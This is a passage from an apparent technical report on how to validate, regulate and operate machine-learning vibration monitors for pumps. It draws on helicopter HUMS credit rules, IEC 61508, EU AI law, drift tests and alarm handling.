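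False alarms are much easier to measure. With 720 pump-months of running a year, one year without a false alarm would put an upper bound on the rate of about 0.4% of pump-months.

Counting catches and misses also throws away information, because an indicator that barely crosses the alarm limit counts the same as one far above it. The builder can instead record, for each failure, the indicator's value at the last moment when the crew can still act in time. If these values are Gaussian across pumps, seven failures can support a 99% detection rate with 95% confidence, provided that their average is at least 4.6 sample standard deviations above the alarm limit. With counting alone, seven catches in seven failures support a rate of only 65% at the same confidence. The higher rate depends entirely on the Gaussian assumption, and seven values are too few to reveal a rare kind of bearing failure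 that causes little vibration.

### Where other evidence can come from

No plant will wait 25 years to observe 59 failures. In *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes other evidence an applicant may use to show that a helicopter's vibration monitor works. Direct evidence comes from service on the same or a similar machine, tests with natural or deliberately created faults, and trials on the machine itself. Indirect evidence includes the technology's record elsewhere and models of how a fault produces vibration.

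On a seeded-fault rig, engineers damage a part on purpose, for example by cutting a pit into a bearing ring, and see whether the monitor responds. They can make as many faults as their budget allows and know the size of each one, but they can't learn how often natural damage looks like theirs. EASA warns that damaged parts run under harsh conditions may vibrate quite differently from parts in service. A test designed to show how fast a fault grows is therefore usually a poor test of how easily the monitor detects it. Each test also needs different parts, so ten recordings of one pitted bearing count as a single test.

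EASA allows engineers to repeat a test if something else on the rig broke and spoiled the vibration data, if the seeded damage never started the intended fault, or if they damaged the part too much. A missed fault is not one of these reasons, so the result stands if the data are valid.

Accelerated wear tests produce real damage from start to failure, so they show whether the readings change before failure and in what order. However, the warning time measured in these tests does not apply to machines in service. Converting ten minutes of warning on a test rig such as PRONOSTIA into weeks on a pump requires a wear law, which is the kind of physical model the builder has chosen not to use.

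Simulation is inexpensive and can cover combinations of load, temperature and sensor error that a plant might not see in decades. But it includes only faults that somebody thought of, so detecting them adds little evidence that the monitor is reliable. Any fault the monitor misses in simulation is still worth investigating.

The pumps that the crew replaced while they still worked may be the best source of new evidence. Suppose the crew strips all 30, finds seven with badly worn bearings, and confirms from the log that the monitor would have flagged all seven before removal. The plant then has 15 bearing cases without a miss, which raises the lower bound for bearings from 69% to 82%. The crew has to strip the unflagged pumps too, since opening only the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not misses. The plant should decide beforehand how much wear the monitor ought to detect, because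 a monitor that had not yet flagged a slightly worn bearing might still have done so in time.

For monitors whose alarm limits are still being refined, EASA wants checks on whether parts removed after an alert were really damaged and whether the monitor had flagged damage found by other means. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) revised CAP 753, its guidance for helicopter operators, partly for this reason. According to the CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring* (2018), the update added a process for getting detailed reports on component condition back to operators in good time.

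A plant can also run the monitor alongside the existing maintenance schedule without acting on its output. This tests things that recorded data leave out, such as cables, software updates and whether anyone reads the alarms. Two years on 60 pumps would measure false alarms well but include only about five failures. Even if the monitor caught all five, that would show with 95% confidence only that it detects at least 55% of failures. If a failure could hurt someone, though, the crew must inspect a flagged pump at once, which confirms or refutes the alarm but doesn't show how long the pump would have run before failing.

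Pooling data from several plants provides failures faster. Twenty plants with three failures each have 60 in total, enough to prove a 95% detection rate if the monitor catches every one. Suppose one plant mounted its sensors on loose brackets, so the monitor there catches only half the failures on average. It still has a 1 in 8 chance of catching all three, which would leave the pooled score perfect. The 95% applies to the average across plants, so operators who want to rely on it at their own plant have to show that their pumps, sensors and working conditions resemble those at the others.

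### How helicopter regulators grant maintenance credit

Aviation has the most developed rules for letting a monitor replace maintenance. Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit* traces the word "credit" to the early 1990s, when operators asked for vibration monitoring to improve safety. Regulators approved the equipment on a "no hazard, no credit" basis, meaning they accepted that it posed no danger to the aircraft but did not approve what it was supposed to do.

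If a monitor only supplies extra information, EASA requires its manuals to state that nobody may rely on it for safety and that it replaces none of the existing maintenance on which safety depends. EASA asks for more when a rule requires monitoring for certain flights, such as those offshore, but does not expect direct evidence from tests before approval. It expects that evidence from anyone who wants credit for the monitor, such as permission to lengthen an inspection interval from 10 flight hours to 100.

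A monitor can receive credit only if the shortest expected warning spans at least three reviews of the data. EASA also suggests two to seven tests to show how the failure develops, and two to seven to show that the monitor detects it. The number depends on how severe the failure is, how much it varies, whether the monitor exceeds the minimum standard and whether other inspections would catch the fault.

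By the zero-miss formula, seven catches out of seven prove a detection rate of at least 65%, and two out of two prove at least 22%, so EASA is clearly not relying on counts. It calls the likelihood of detection a qualitative evaluation. The applicant has to assume the worst plausible combination of conditions, add safety factors, and explain physically why the damage changes the vibration. The builder of a purely data-driven monitor may struggle to give that explanation without knowing why an alarm went off. The suggested numbers are also meant for processing techniques the industry already has experience with, so a new kind of network may need more tests.

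EASA accepts alerts from machine learning if they are backed by the same proof as any other alert. Without that proof, the applicant may offer them as an extra, but nobody may use them to obtain credit or to decide how to handle another alert.

Approval normally leads to a supervised introduction into service covering at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours. The reference targets include fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours across the fleet, and more than one alert in five leading to necessary maintenance. EASA applies the 100% target for detecting damage only if damage occurs during the period, and there may be none in 5,000 hours. If the applicant needs this period to complete the proof, EASA may grant only part of the credit, or none, until the results are in.

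In the United States, the corresponding guidance is section MG 15 of Advisory Circular 29-2C from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Lougee's *HUMS* (2002) lists its main elements, including an assessment of how critical the whole chain is, special treatment of ordinary commercial ground computers, and validation of the credit. EASA stopped recognising MG 15 for vibration monitoring in 2024, while the CAA's *AMC1 SPA.HOFO.155 Vibration health monitoring (VHM) system* refers British applicants for maintenance credit to the American circular. For aircraft health monitoring in general, the FAA's *AC 43-218* (2025) calls a system "certified for credit" if its design approval lets it add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance practices.

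### A safety argument for the pumps

A pump plant does not have to follow any of these rules, but it can use the same method and write a safety argument. The argument states a claim, the limits within which it holds, the evidence, the remaining doubt, and the safeguard that covers that doubt.

Suppose the plant stops each pump every three months to inspect its bearings and wants to do so every six months instead. It could try to show that the monitor combined with six-monthly inspections misses fewer faults than the current arrangement. This is a more modest claim than saying the monitor catches 99% of bearing failures, which the plant could not hope to show with so few failures.

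If a bearing fault is visible for six weeks before failure, a three-monthly inspection falls within those weeks about 46% of the time, so even a perfect inspector misses 54% of faults. The monitor caught all eight bearing failures on record, so the plant can be 95% confident that it misses no more than 31%. Adding inspections every six months can only lower that figure. Eight failures are therefore enough to show that the monitor misses fewer faults than three-monthly inspections, although they prove little about how reliable the monitor is on its own.

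| Part of the argument | For the pumps |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the monitor running, six-monthly bearing inspections miss fewer bearing faults than three-monthly inspections do now |
| Limits of use | Bearing wear only; the present make of pump, at 1,500 or 1,800 rpm; no pump older than those in the test; an engineer reviews the alarms every week |
| Evidence | Timely warning of all eight bearing failures in pumps held out of training; tests with artificial sensor faults; stripped pumps; one year beside the old schedule |
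| Remaining doubt | The monitor may miss up to 31% of bearing failures; some bearings may fail within days; both sensors may drift together |
| Safeguard | A separate temperature trip; six-monthly inspections; a monthly check with a portable instrument; a return to three-monthly inspections if the monitor is off for more than a week or a pump leaves the limits |

Seal checks and crack tests continue unchanged because the claim doesn't cover them. EASA's rule on warning time supports this. Six weeks' warning allows six weekly reviews, twice the rule's minimum, but a shaft crack that gives only three days' warning may cause a failure before the next review.

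The weakest point is the assumption that an inspector can see the fault for six weeks. If it were visible for more than about nine weeks, the present schedule would miss fewer than 31% of faults, and the evidence would no longer support the claim. The eight bearings that failed despite the inspections suggest that the visible period is often shorter, but the plant should check this on stripped pumps before changing anything.

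The argument must also cover the consequences of a miss. At present, 1.6 bearings a year fail despite the inspections. If these failures are 54% of all bearing faults, about three faults begin each year, and under the new arrangement at most 0.9 a year should reach failure. With a trip that fails 2% of the time, independently of the monitor, a bearing would fail with no protection about once in 54 years, compared with once in 31 years now. That is probably acceptable if the pumps carry cool water, but if they carry hot acid past a walkway, the plant may need a better trip before anyone discusses inspections.

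Someone who didn't build the monitor should then look for flaws in the argument, starting with the assumption that the trip and the monitor fail independently.

### Whether a learned model can be a safety function

An operator might want to go further and use the monitor in place of the trip. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only when something goes wrong, such as a trip, each level limits the average probability that the function fails when needed. The table lists these limits and the number of machine failures the monitor would have to catch, without missing any, to show by counting that it meets each limit at 95% confidence.

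| Level | Highest probability of failing when needed | Failures needed | Years for the 60 pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 12 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 125 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1,250 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 12,500 |

Engineers don't prove a conventional trip reliable this way either. They use component failure rates to calculate how often its hardware will fail. For the software, they follow prescribed methods of specification, review and testing, so that a reviewer can trace each piece of code to a requirement. The dispute is over whether anything comparable is possible for a learned model.

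People who think a data-driven monitor can be shown to be reliable enough point out that once a model is no longer being trained, it is ordinary software that always gives the same output for the same input. Some models are also small enough for an engineer to check by hand. The two-sensor pump detector consists of two means, two standard deviations, one direction, its variance and two alarm limits. In other fields, test cases are plentiful. For example, engineers can stage thousands of tests for a camera system that must recognise a person beside a machine, so even the 2,995 needed for SIL 3 are feasible.

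The objection is that reviewing the pump detector's code shows only that it computes the distance correctly. The review can't show that every failing bearing produces a large distance, because that depends on how bearings fail, and no written requirement covers it. If engineers could specify exactly what a failing pump looks like, they would hardly need a learned model. Test cases cover only the conditions in which they were collected, and after retraining, the earlier test results may no longer hold. Adding a second model helps less than adding a second pressure switch, because two models trained on the same 12 failures are likely to miss the same new one. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults in the safety system itself at SIL 2 and above, but this doesn't settle whether monitors can use it.

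Official guidance does not rule out either route. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report (TR 5469), covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. It offers methods, but nobody can certify a product against it. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to replace it, and BSI, the British standards body, describes the series' scope as including the same two routes. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

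Aviation regulators have also moved cautiously, in two 2024 documents that are guidance rather than law. EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, but not more autonomous ones. The FAA's roadmap separates models that stay fixed after training from models that keep learning in service, and proposes starting with simpler, lower-risk uses.

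EASA's helicopter rules allow a monitoring system to fail more often if an independent inspection could also find the fault. If a missed fault could be catastrophic and nothing else would catch it, EASA wants the system to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. If an independent inspection has at least one good chance to find the fault, the limit can rise to once in ten million hours. These limits cover breakdowns and errors of the system, and the applicant must show separately that the system can recognise damage. EASA also considers it very difficult to make vibration monitoring reliable enough to use for warnings that a pilot must land immediately.

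The dispute makes no practical difference for the pumps. Catching twelve failures out of twelve demonstrates a detection rate of at least 78%, which is below even the 90% required for SIL 1. The conventional trip therefore has to perform the safety function, and the monitor can run alongside it.

### When EU law treats the monitor as a safety component

In the European Union, the same software can be an ordinary maintenance tool in one plant and a regulated safety component in another. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), specifies that a safety function is one intended to prevent or reduce such risks. The amendment excludes AI used only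 for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting the work could harm people or property, and give worn parts as an example. A supplier who advertises a pump monitor as protection against injuries has therefore probably described a safety component, while one who advertises less downtime may not have, as long as a missed alarm endangers nobody. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them in May 2026, before the amendment.

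An AI safety component in machinery is high-risk, the category with the heavy obligations, only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The law requires this for listed types of product, which do not include ordinary industrial pumps. But the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027, also lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* describes the treatment of such systems as central to the new rules. A monitor that keeps retraining itself in service easily fits the phrase. It is less clear whether a model that is trained once and then stays fixed also fits, so a supplier should settle the point with an assessment body before selling one as a safety device.

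Under the July amendment, the main technical requirements for machine builders using high-risk AI will also come through the Machinery Regulation rather than directly through the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission still has to write these requirements, which are to apply by 2 August 2028.

Pumps in a public water supply fall under the AI Act's separate part on critical infrastructure, which applies from 2 December 2027 and doesn't depend on an outside assessment of the product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) read the term more narrowly here. A monitor counts if skipping the maintenance it calls for could directly threaten the physical integrity of the infrastructure and cause harm, but tools that only inform or optimise don't count. If a standby pump takes over whenever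 one fails, a missed bearing alarm probably has no such effect.

| Rules | Monitor as extra advice, schedule unchanged | Monitor that replaces or delays inspections |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, large helicopters | The credit rules do not apply; the manuals must state that it replaces no required maintenance | Full proof, with direct evidence |
| FAA, MG 15 and AC 43-218 | Not certified for credit | Design approval for the credit |
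| IEC 61508 | No SIL, if the plant claims no reduction in risk from it | Relevant once the plant counts it as part of a safety function |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Normally outside the AI requirements | AI requirements by 2 August 2028, if it is a high-risk safety component |
| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | Outside, if it only informs | High-risk from 2 December 2027, if it directly protects the infrastructure |

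The columns show only the usual case, because EU law gives more weight to the supplier's stated purpose and the consequences of a failure than to an "advisory" label. A plant that builds a monitor for its own use also counts as its provider under the AI Act and has the provider's duties if the system is high-risk. Even where none of these rules applies, EU workplace law requires employers to keep their machines safe through adequate maintenance, and buying a monitor doesn't transfer that duty to the supplier.

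## Running the monitor in service

The safety argument for the pumps is based on the monitor as it was when it was approved. After that, sensors age, suppliers change their parts, and the crew decides for itself which alarms to trust. Plant staff therefore have to keep checking that the argument still holds.

### What to watch

| Signal | Example | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of readings | A pump's vibration is higher this quarter than last year | Take a reading with a portable instrument |
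| Alarm rate | Seven alarms in a quarter, or none for six months | Look for a changed limit or lost data |
| Disagreement with inspections | An inspector finds a worn bearing in a pump that raised no alarm | Replay that pump's readings through the monitor |
| Jump in predicted life | A prediction falls from 300 days to 180 in a week | See whether other pumps jumped at the same time |

With the error rates assumed earlier, the 60 pumps produce about 9.5 alarms a year, both real and false. If alarms occur independently, the chance of seven or more in one quarter is about 1%, and so is the chance of none in six months. Either result is therefore a reason to investigate. On the helicopter G-REDL, for example, a badly closed data card kept every alert off the screen. The FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (AC 43-218, 2022) asks operators to explain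 how staff will learn that part of the chain from sensor to analysis is missing.

A jump in one pump's predicted life probably comes from its bearing or sensor, but a software update is the more likely cause if the predictions for 40 pumps jump in the same hour.

Inspections give the best evidence because they compare the monitor with the machine itself, but they take time to accumulate. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that prediction errors may grow only after conditions have changed. Plants therefore also watch the readings, which arrive every hour.

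### A drift test on one pump

Drift is a lasting change in the data after a model goes into service. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, the basis of one of the drift detectors listed in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025), compares a set of recent readings with a reference set. Its statistic is

D = max |F₀(x) − F₁(x)|,

where F₀(x) is the share of reference readings at or below x, F₁(x) is the same share for the recent readings, and the maximum is over all values of x. If n reference readings and m recent ones are independent and come from the same distribution, D exceeds

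1.63 × √[(n + m)/(nm)]

about 1% of the time.

Suppose the plant takes one reading a day from a pump's near sensor, always with the pump running at the same speed. It has 360 readings from a healthy reference year and 90 from the latest quarter, so the limit is 0.19. In the reference year, 70% of readings were at or below 2.1 mm/s, compared with only 45% in the latest quarter. If that is the largest gap, D is 0.25, which is above the limit, so the test indicates drift.

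Using every hourly reading would lower the limit to 0.04, but hourly readings aren't independent. If consecutive readings have a correlation of 0.9, the test would signal drift in nearly every quarter, even on a healthy pump. Readings a day apart would have a correlation of only about 0.08. Testing both sensors on 60 pumps every quarter makes 480 tests a year, which should still produce about five false signals.

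### Why drift is a poor guide to errors

The pump's higher readings could come from a worn bearing, a drifting sensor or a heavier load. If the pump is only working harder, the detector may be as accurate as before.

Predictions can also go wrong without any drift in the readings. Suppose the plant starts buying bearings that wear at the usual rate but break when the health indicator reaches 7 instead of 10. A pump whose indicator is at 4 and rising by 0.02 a day has 150 days left, but the monitor still predicts 300. All its readings up to the failure look like those of earlier pumps, so a test on readings alone cannot detect the change.

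*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that tests on a model's inputs can be too sensitive because they ignore how well the model performs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes input drift as weakly correlated with lost performance. Engineers still use input tests because the true outcomes arrive late or never.

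*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to signal only the harmful changes. The method trains a network whose last layer is a probability distribution, from which it can draw many slightly different versions of the model. It measures how often each version disagrees with the main model on a batch of familiar inputs, and keeps the highest rate. Repeating this on many batches gives a set of normal values. In service, the method raises a warning if the highest disagreement rate on new inputs reaches a chosen upper quantile of those values.

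For the pumps, the model might predict each week whether each pump will fail within 30 days, which gives about 240 predictions a month. If the highest disagreement rate stays below 4% in 95% of normal months and then reaches 9%, the plant should investigate. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on medical records and images, and their guarantees depend on assumptions about the kind of shift. The method would probably miss the change to the new bearings, because every version of the model was trained on data from the old ones and would make the same wrong prediction.

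### How early replacement removes the evidence

When a monitor works well, the crew can prevent most failures, which leaves few to measure its performance against. If it detects 95% of the fleet's 2.4 failures a year and the crew replaces each flagged pump in time, about one pump fails every eight years. The monitor will have missed that one, so a detection rate calculated only from pumps that failed would be zero.

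Retraining on these records can do more harm. Suppose that over several years 20 pumps show a strong vibration signal, and 16 of them would fail within three months if left alone. The monitor flags all 20. The crew replaces 18 in time, and the other two fail while waiting for spares. The records now contain two failures among 20 pumps, so a new model trained on them estimates their risk of failure at 10% instead of 80%. A crew that trusts the new model will stop replacing such pumps, and most of them will fail. A third model, trained on those failures, will estimate the risk at 80% again.

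Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this problem mainly with medical examples. The first model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for readings X. Its successor estimates

E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)],

where do(ρ₀) means that someone calculated the old model's score and gave it to people who could act on it. They prove that repeated retraining of this kind can settle on a model that predicts its own effect, or swing permanently between two values. They also show that a better fitting method can produce worse results in service, so managers may reject an improved model.

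Treating the 18 replaced pumps as censored records avoids labelling them as healthy, but it leaves only two pumps from which to learn what happens after the signal.

Liley and colleagues discuss three remedies: modelling the interventions explicitly, controlling when people intervene, and keeping a hold-out set of cases in which nobody acts on the score. A hold-out set would mean letting some flagged pumps keep running. That may be acceptable for a cool-water pump with a standby pump and a working trip, but not where a failure could injure someone.

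Most plants can do three simpler things:

- **Inspect every removed pump.** As with the stripped pumps in the safety argument, confirmed wear after an alarm counts as a detection. The CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018) asks operators to report parts removed because of in-service failures linked to alerts, together with the vibration data and the name of the repair shop.
- **Record why each pump came out.** The entry should separate failure, alarm, schedule and convenience, and include the model version, its last output and the condition of the parts.
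- **Check pumps that raised no alarm.** The six-monthly bearing inspections in the safety argument already provide about 120 such checks a year. If none finds a fault that the monitor missed, the plant can be 95% confident that fewer than about 2.5% of unflagged pumps have one at any time, treating the checks as independent. Inspectors should write down what they find before they see the monitor's output.

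### Retraining and change control

Drift alone is a weak reason to retrain. If a loose sensor caused the drift, retraining would teach the model to treat that sensor's readings as normal. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) lists five responses when a model moves away from its validated conditions: continue, retrain, roll back to an earlier version, fall back to another method or escalate to a person. For the pumps, better reasons to retrain are a missed fault, several new failure records, or a new make of pump or bearing.

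| Change | Tests to repeat before use |
|---|---|
| Software update with the same model | Replay stored readings and check that the outputs match |
| New alarm limit | False alarms and missed failures on held-out pumps |
| Retraining on new records | Errors on held-out pumps, coverage and artificial sensor faults |
| New type of sensor | All the retraining tests, then a trial beside the present version |
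| New speed or make of pump | All the retraining tests, the tests under changed conditions, then a trial |

Raising an alarm limit can hide a failing machine. The CAA wants the organisation that designed the monitor to agree to any change of limit, and warns against raising limits so far to avoid false alarms that the monitor misses developing failures. The FAA allows operators to act earlier than the manufacturer requires. For example, an airline may replace a brake with 5% of its wear life left, rather than at the manufacturer's 2%. A plant can apply the same principle by making it easier to lower a limit than to raise one.

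Suppose the plant has collected six new failures since approval. The old model was not trained on any of them, but the new model was trained on all six. To compare the two fairly, the builder should score the new model by leaving out one pump at a time, as in the original test.

Only the pumps on which the two versions disagree help show which is better. If the versions are equally good, the chance that five disagreements all favour the new one is 1 in 32. With six failures, the versions will seldom disagree five times, so the plant usually can't show that the new one detects more failures. It can still require the new version to catch every failure the old one caught, and run both for a quarter to compare their false alarms.

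The plant should keep the old model with its alarm limits and healthy baselines, and decide in advance when to go back to it, for example after a confirmed fault that the old model flagged and the new one missed. If the plant changed the model because it installed different sensors, the old model no longer suits the data, so the crew should return to scheduled inspections if the new one fails.

### After a repair or a new sensor

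A repaired pump may need a new healthy baseline, because a new bearing can vibrate differently from the one it replaced. The crew should check the repair with a portable instrument first, so that the monitor doesn't learn the vibration of a badly fitted bearing as normal. The pump stays on its inspection schedule until the new baseline is ready.

Learning a new baseline after a sensor replacement can hide wear. Suppose a pump vibrated at 2 mm/s when healthy, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm/s, and wear has since raised it to 2.6 mm/s. A baseline learned now would be centered on 2.6 mm/s, so the monitor would miss a rise of three standard deviations. Keeping the old baseline can cause false alarms. If the new sensor reads 10% too high, more than a third of a healthy pump's readings will exceed the detector's limit for squared prediction error. It is better to run the old and new sensors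 side by side, or compare each with the portable instrument, and correct the new sensor's scale.

Records also have to follow the machine. If the crew moves a pump to another position, the monitor needs that pump's history, not the position's. The FAA describes a similar problem for airlines that exchange parts between monitored and unmonitored aircraft, and suggests tracking the parts or keeping them separate.

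### How people respond to alarms

In the earlier example, only one alarm in four is real. The chance that the next eight alarms are all false is therefore about 10%, and many technicians will see such a run.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes one predictive-maintenance project in which frequent false warnings burdened the plant's operators and threatened their trust in the system. The operators responded by pooling the warnings and deciding which were urgent, often with help from specialists. They also documented the warnings, which the developers could use to improve the system.

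Pooling is sensible if someone looks at the alarms soon enough. Suppose the crew reviews pump alarms once a month instead of once a week. If an alarm comes six weeks before a bearing fails, the crew may not see it until 12 days before the failure, which is too late to order a spare that takes two weeks to arrive.

The plant can measure such changes. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) lists the number of alarms, their acknowledgement and response times among the data that help show operators' workload and errors. Sindewald, Latini and Rice, in *Alert Lifecycle and Best Practices for Predictive Maintenance Alert Lifecycle Management*, compare the number of alerts per flight with the number that airlines act on. The three Boeing engineers suggest reviewing alerts that users often reject or let expire, and retiring those that no longer work, because keeping them causes fatigue and distrust. But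 a rejected alert may be correct. The engineers who checked G-WNSR's vibration data dismissed a correct reading as a software glitch.

Anyone at the plant should be able to stop a pump they think is failing, whatever the monitor shows. Dismissing an alarm should require a physical check, a written reason and the agreement of a second qualified person, and the dismissal should expire after a set time. In American aviation, anyone who uses monitoring data to decide that an aircraft is airworthy needs the appropriate mechanic's or repairman's certificate. The FAA holds the airline responsible even if it pays another company to run the monitoring.

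An alarm should give the technician enough information to start work. For one pump, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | Near-bearing vibration is 2.9 mm/s; normal at this speed is 2.0 |
| Since when | Rising for nine days, with a chart of the past month |
| Likely causes | Bearing wear or a loose sensor |
| First check | Take a portable reading at the near bearing by Thursday |
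| Predicted life | 60 days, with a lower bound of 25 |
| Limits of use | Speed and age are within the tested range |
| Similar alarms | Four before: one worn bearing, two loose sensors, one unexplained |

The list of similar alarms shows the technician how often such alarms were real. It also makes it normal to report a loose sensor, so nobody feels pressured to find a fault in the pump.

### When the monitor is suspended

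A plant that inspects less often because of a monitor needs a schedule to return to when the monitor stops working. The FAA notes that technicians may have to go back to the manual task when data is missing. The CAA limits British helicopters to 25 flying hours without assessed data, or 10 for an indicator under close monitoring. It also has each operator propose its own limits for flying with parts of the monitoring system out of service.

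Under the pump plant's safety argument, the plant must go back to inspecting bearings every three months if the monitor is off for more than a week. The week should start at the last reading an engineer reviewed, not when someone notices the fault.

| Event | Which pumps | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewed data for a week | All affected pumps | Takes portable readings within three days, completes overdue inspections within two weeks, then inspects every three months |
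| Speed, load or age outside the tested range | That pump | The same, starting at once |
| A missed bearing fault that the monitor should have caught | All pumps of that make | The same, until someone finds the cause |

The two-week inspection deadline is based on the bearing's six-week warning. If a fault becomes detectable just after the last review, one week passes before the suspension and up to two more before the inspection. That leaves at least three weeks to get a spare, which takes two.

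This deadline may be hard to meet. If the six-monthly inspections are spread evenly over the year, half of the 60 pumps were last inspected more than three months ago, so 30 become overdue on the day of the suspension. The crew has been inspecting only ten a month. The plant therefore has to arrange extra inspectors before it reduces the inspection schedule. The overdue inspections have to start with the pumps that have open alarms or have waited longest.

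The old schedule may also need revising. Its three-month interval may be too long if the pumps now run faster than they did when the plant chose it.

### Results from the field

Measured results from working plants are scarce. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) finds that railways still make only limited use of such models in operation, despite rapid progress in the methods. Swiss Federal Railways has gone further with track inspection, using diagnostic trains and AI to examine around 2,000 km instead of sending staff to inspect the tracks on foot, according to Le News' *How Swiss Rail uses AI to find track defects* (2026). However, the distance covered does not measure how many defects the system misses.

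The CAA gives one of the few detection figures from service, though it comes from a mid-1990s review and concerns conventional vibration monitoring. The review concluded that helicopter systems could detect about 70% of the failure modes that had occurred in the parts they were designed to monitor. This is a share of failure modes, not individual failures, so it can't be compared directly with the pump monitor's detection rate.

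*From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) tested a failure predictor on a ship's compressed-air system from the Italian shipbuilder Fincantieri, using eight fault scenarios that the company supplied. Results depended heavily on the alarm threshold, which the researchers varied from 1.5 to 10.5. Values between 7.5 and 9 gave a good balance between detecting failures and avoiding false alarms. Because the researchers identified this range from the test results themselves, a shipowner would need to confirm it on other data.

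Boeing's engineers report no error rates, but their account of a cooling-air valve on the 737 MAX shows how long an alert can need attention. The first version of the alert detected a tearing seal from flight recordings, which took one or two days to arrive and process. A later version ran on the aircraft and removed the delay. The supplier then redesigned the valve, which made both alerts obsolete on modified aircraft. So many valves needed the change that retiring the alerts has taken years. Airlines now want an alert for the new valve, whose failure modes are less clear.

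Language models are also starting to be used in condition monitoring. *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested a prototype that generates alarms and answers questions about past cases. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, it raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm. On a larger set of annotated data, 75% of its alarms were meaningful. The paper describes both figures as much better than those of existing systems, but acknowledges that the comparison is difficult because analysts judge existing systems on different data. With only 20 tests, the true false-alarm rate could also be anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. Even at 5%, weekly checks on 60 pumps would produce about 156 false alarms a year.
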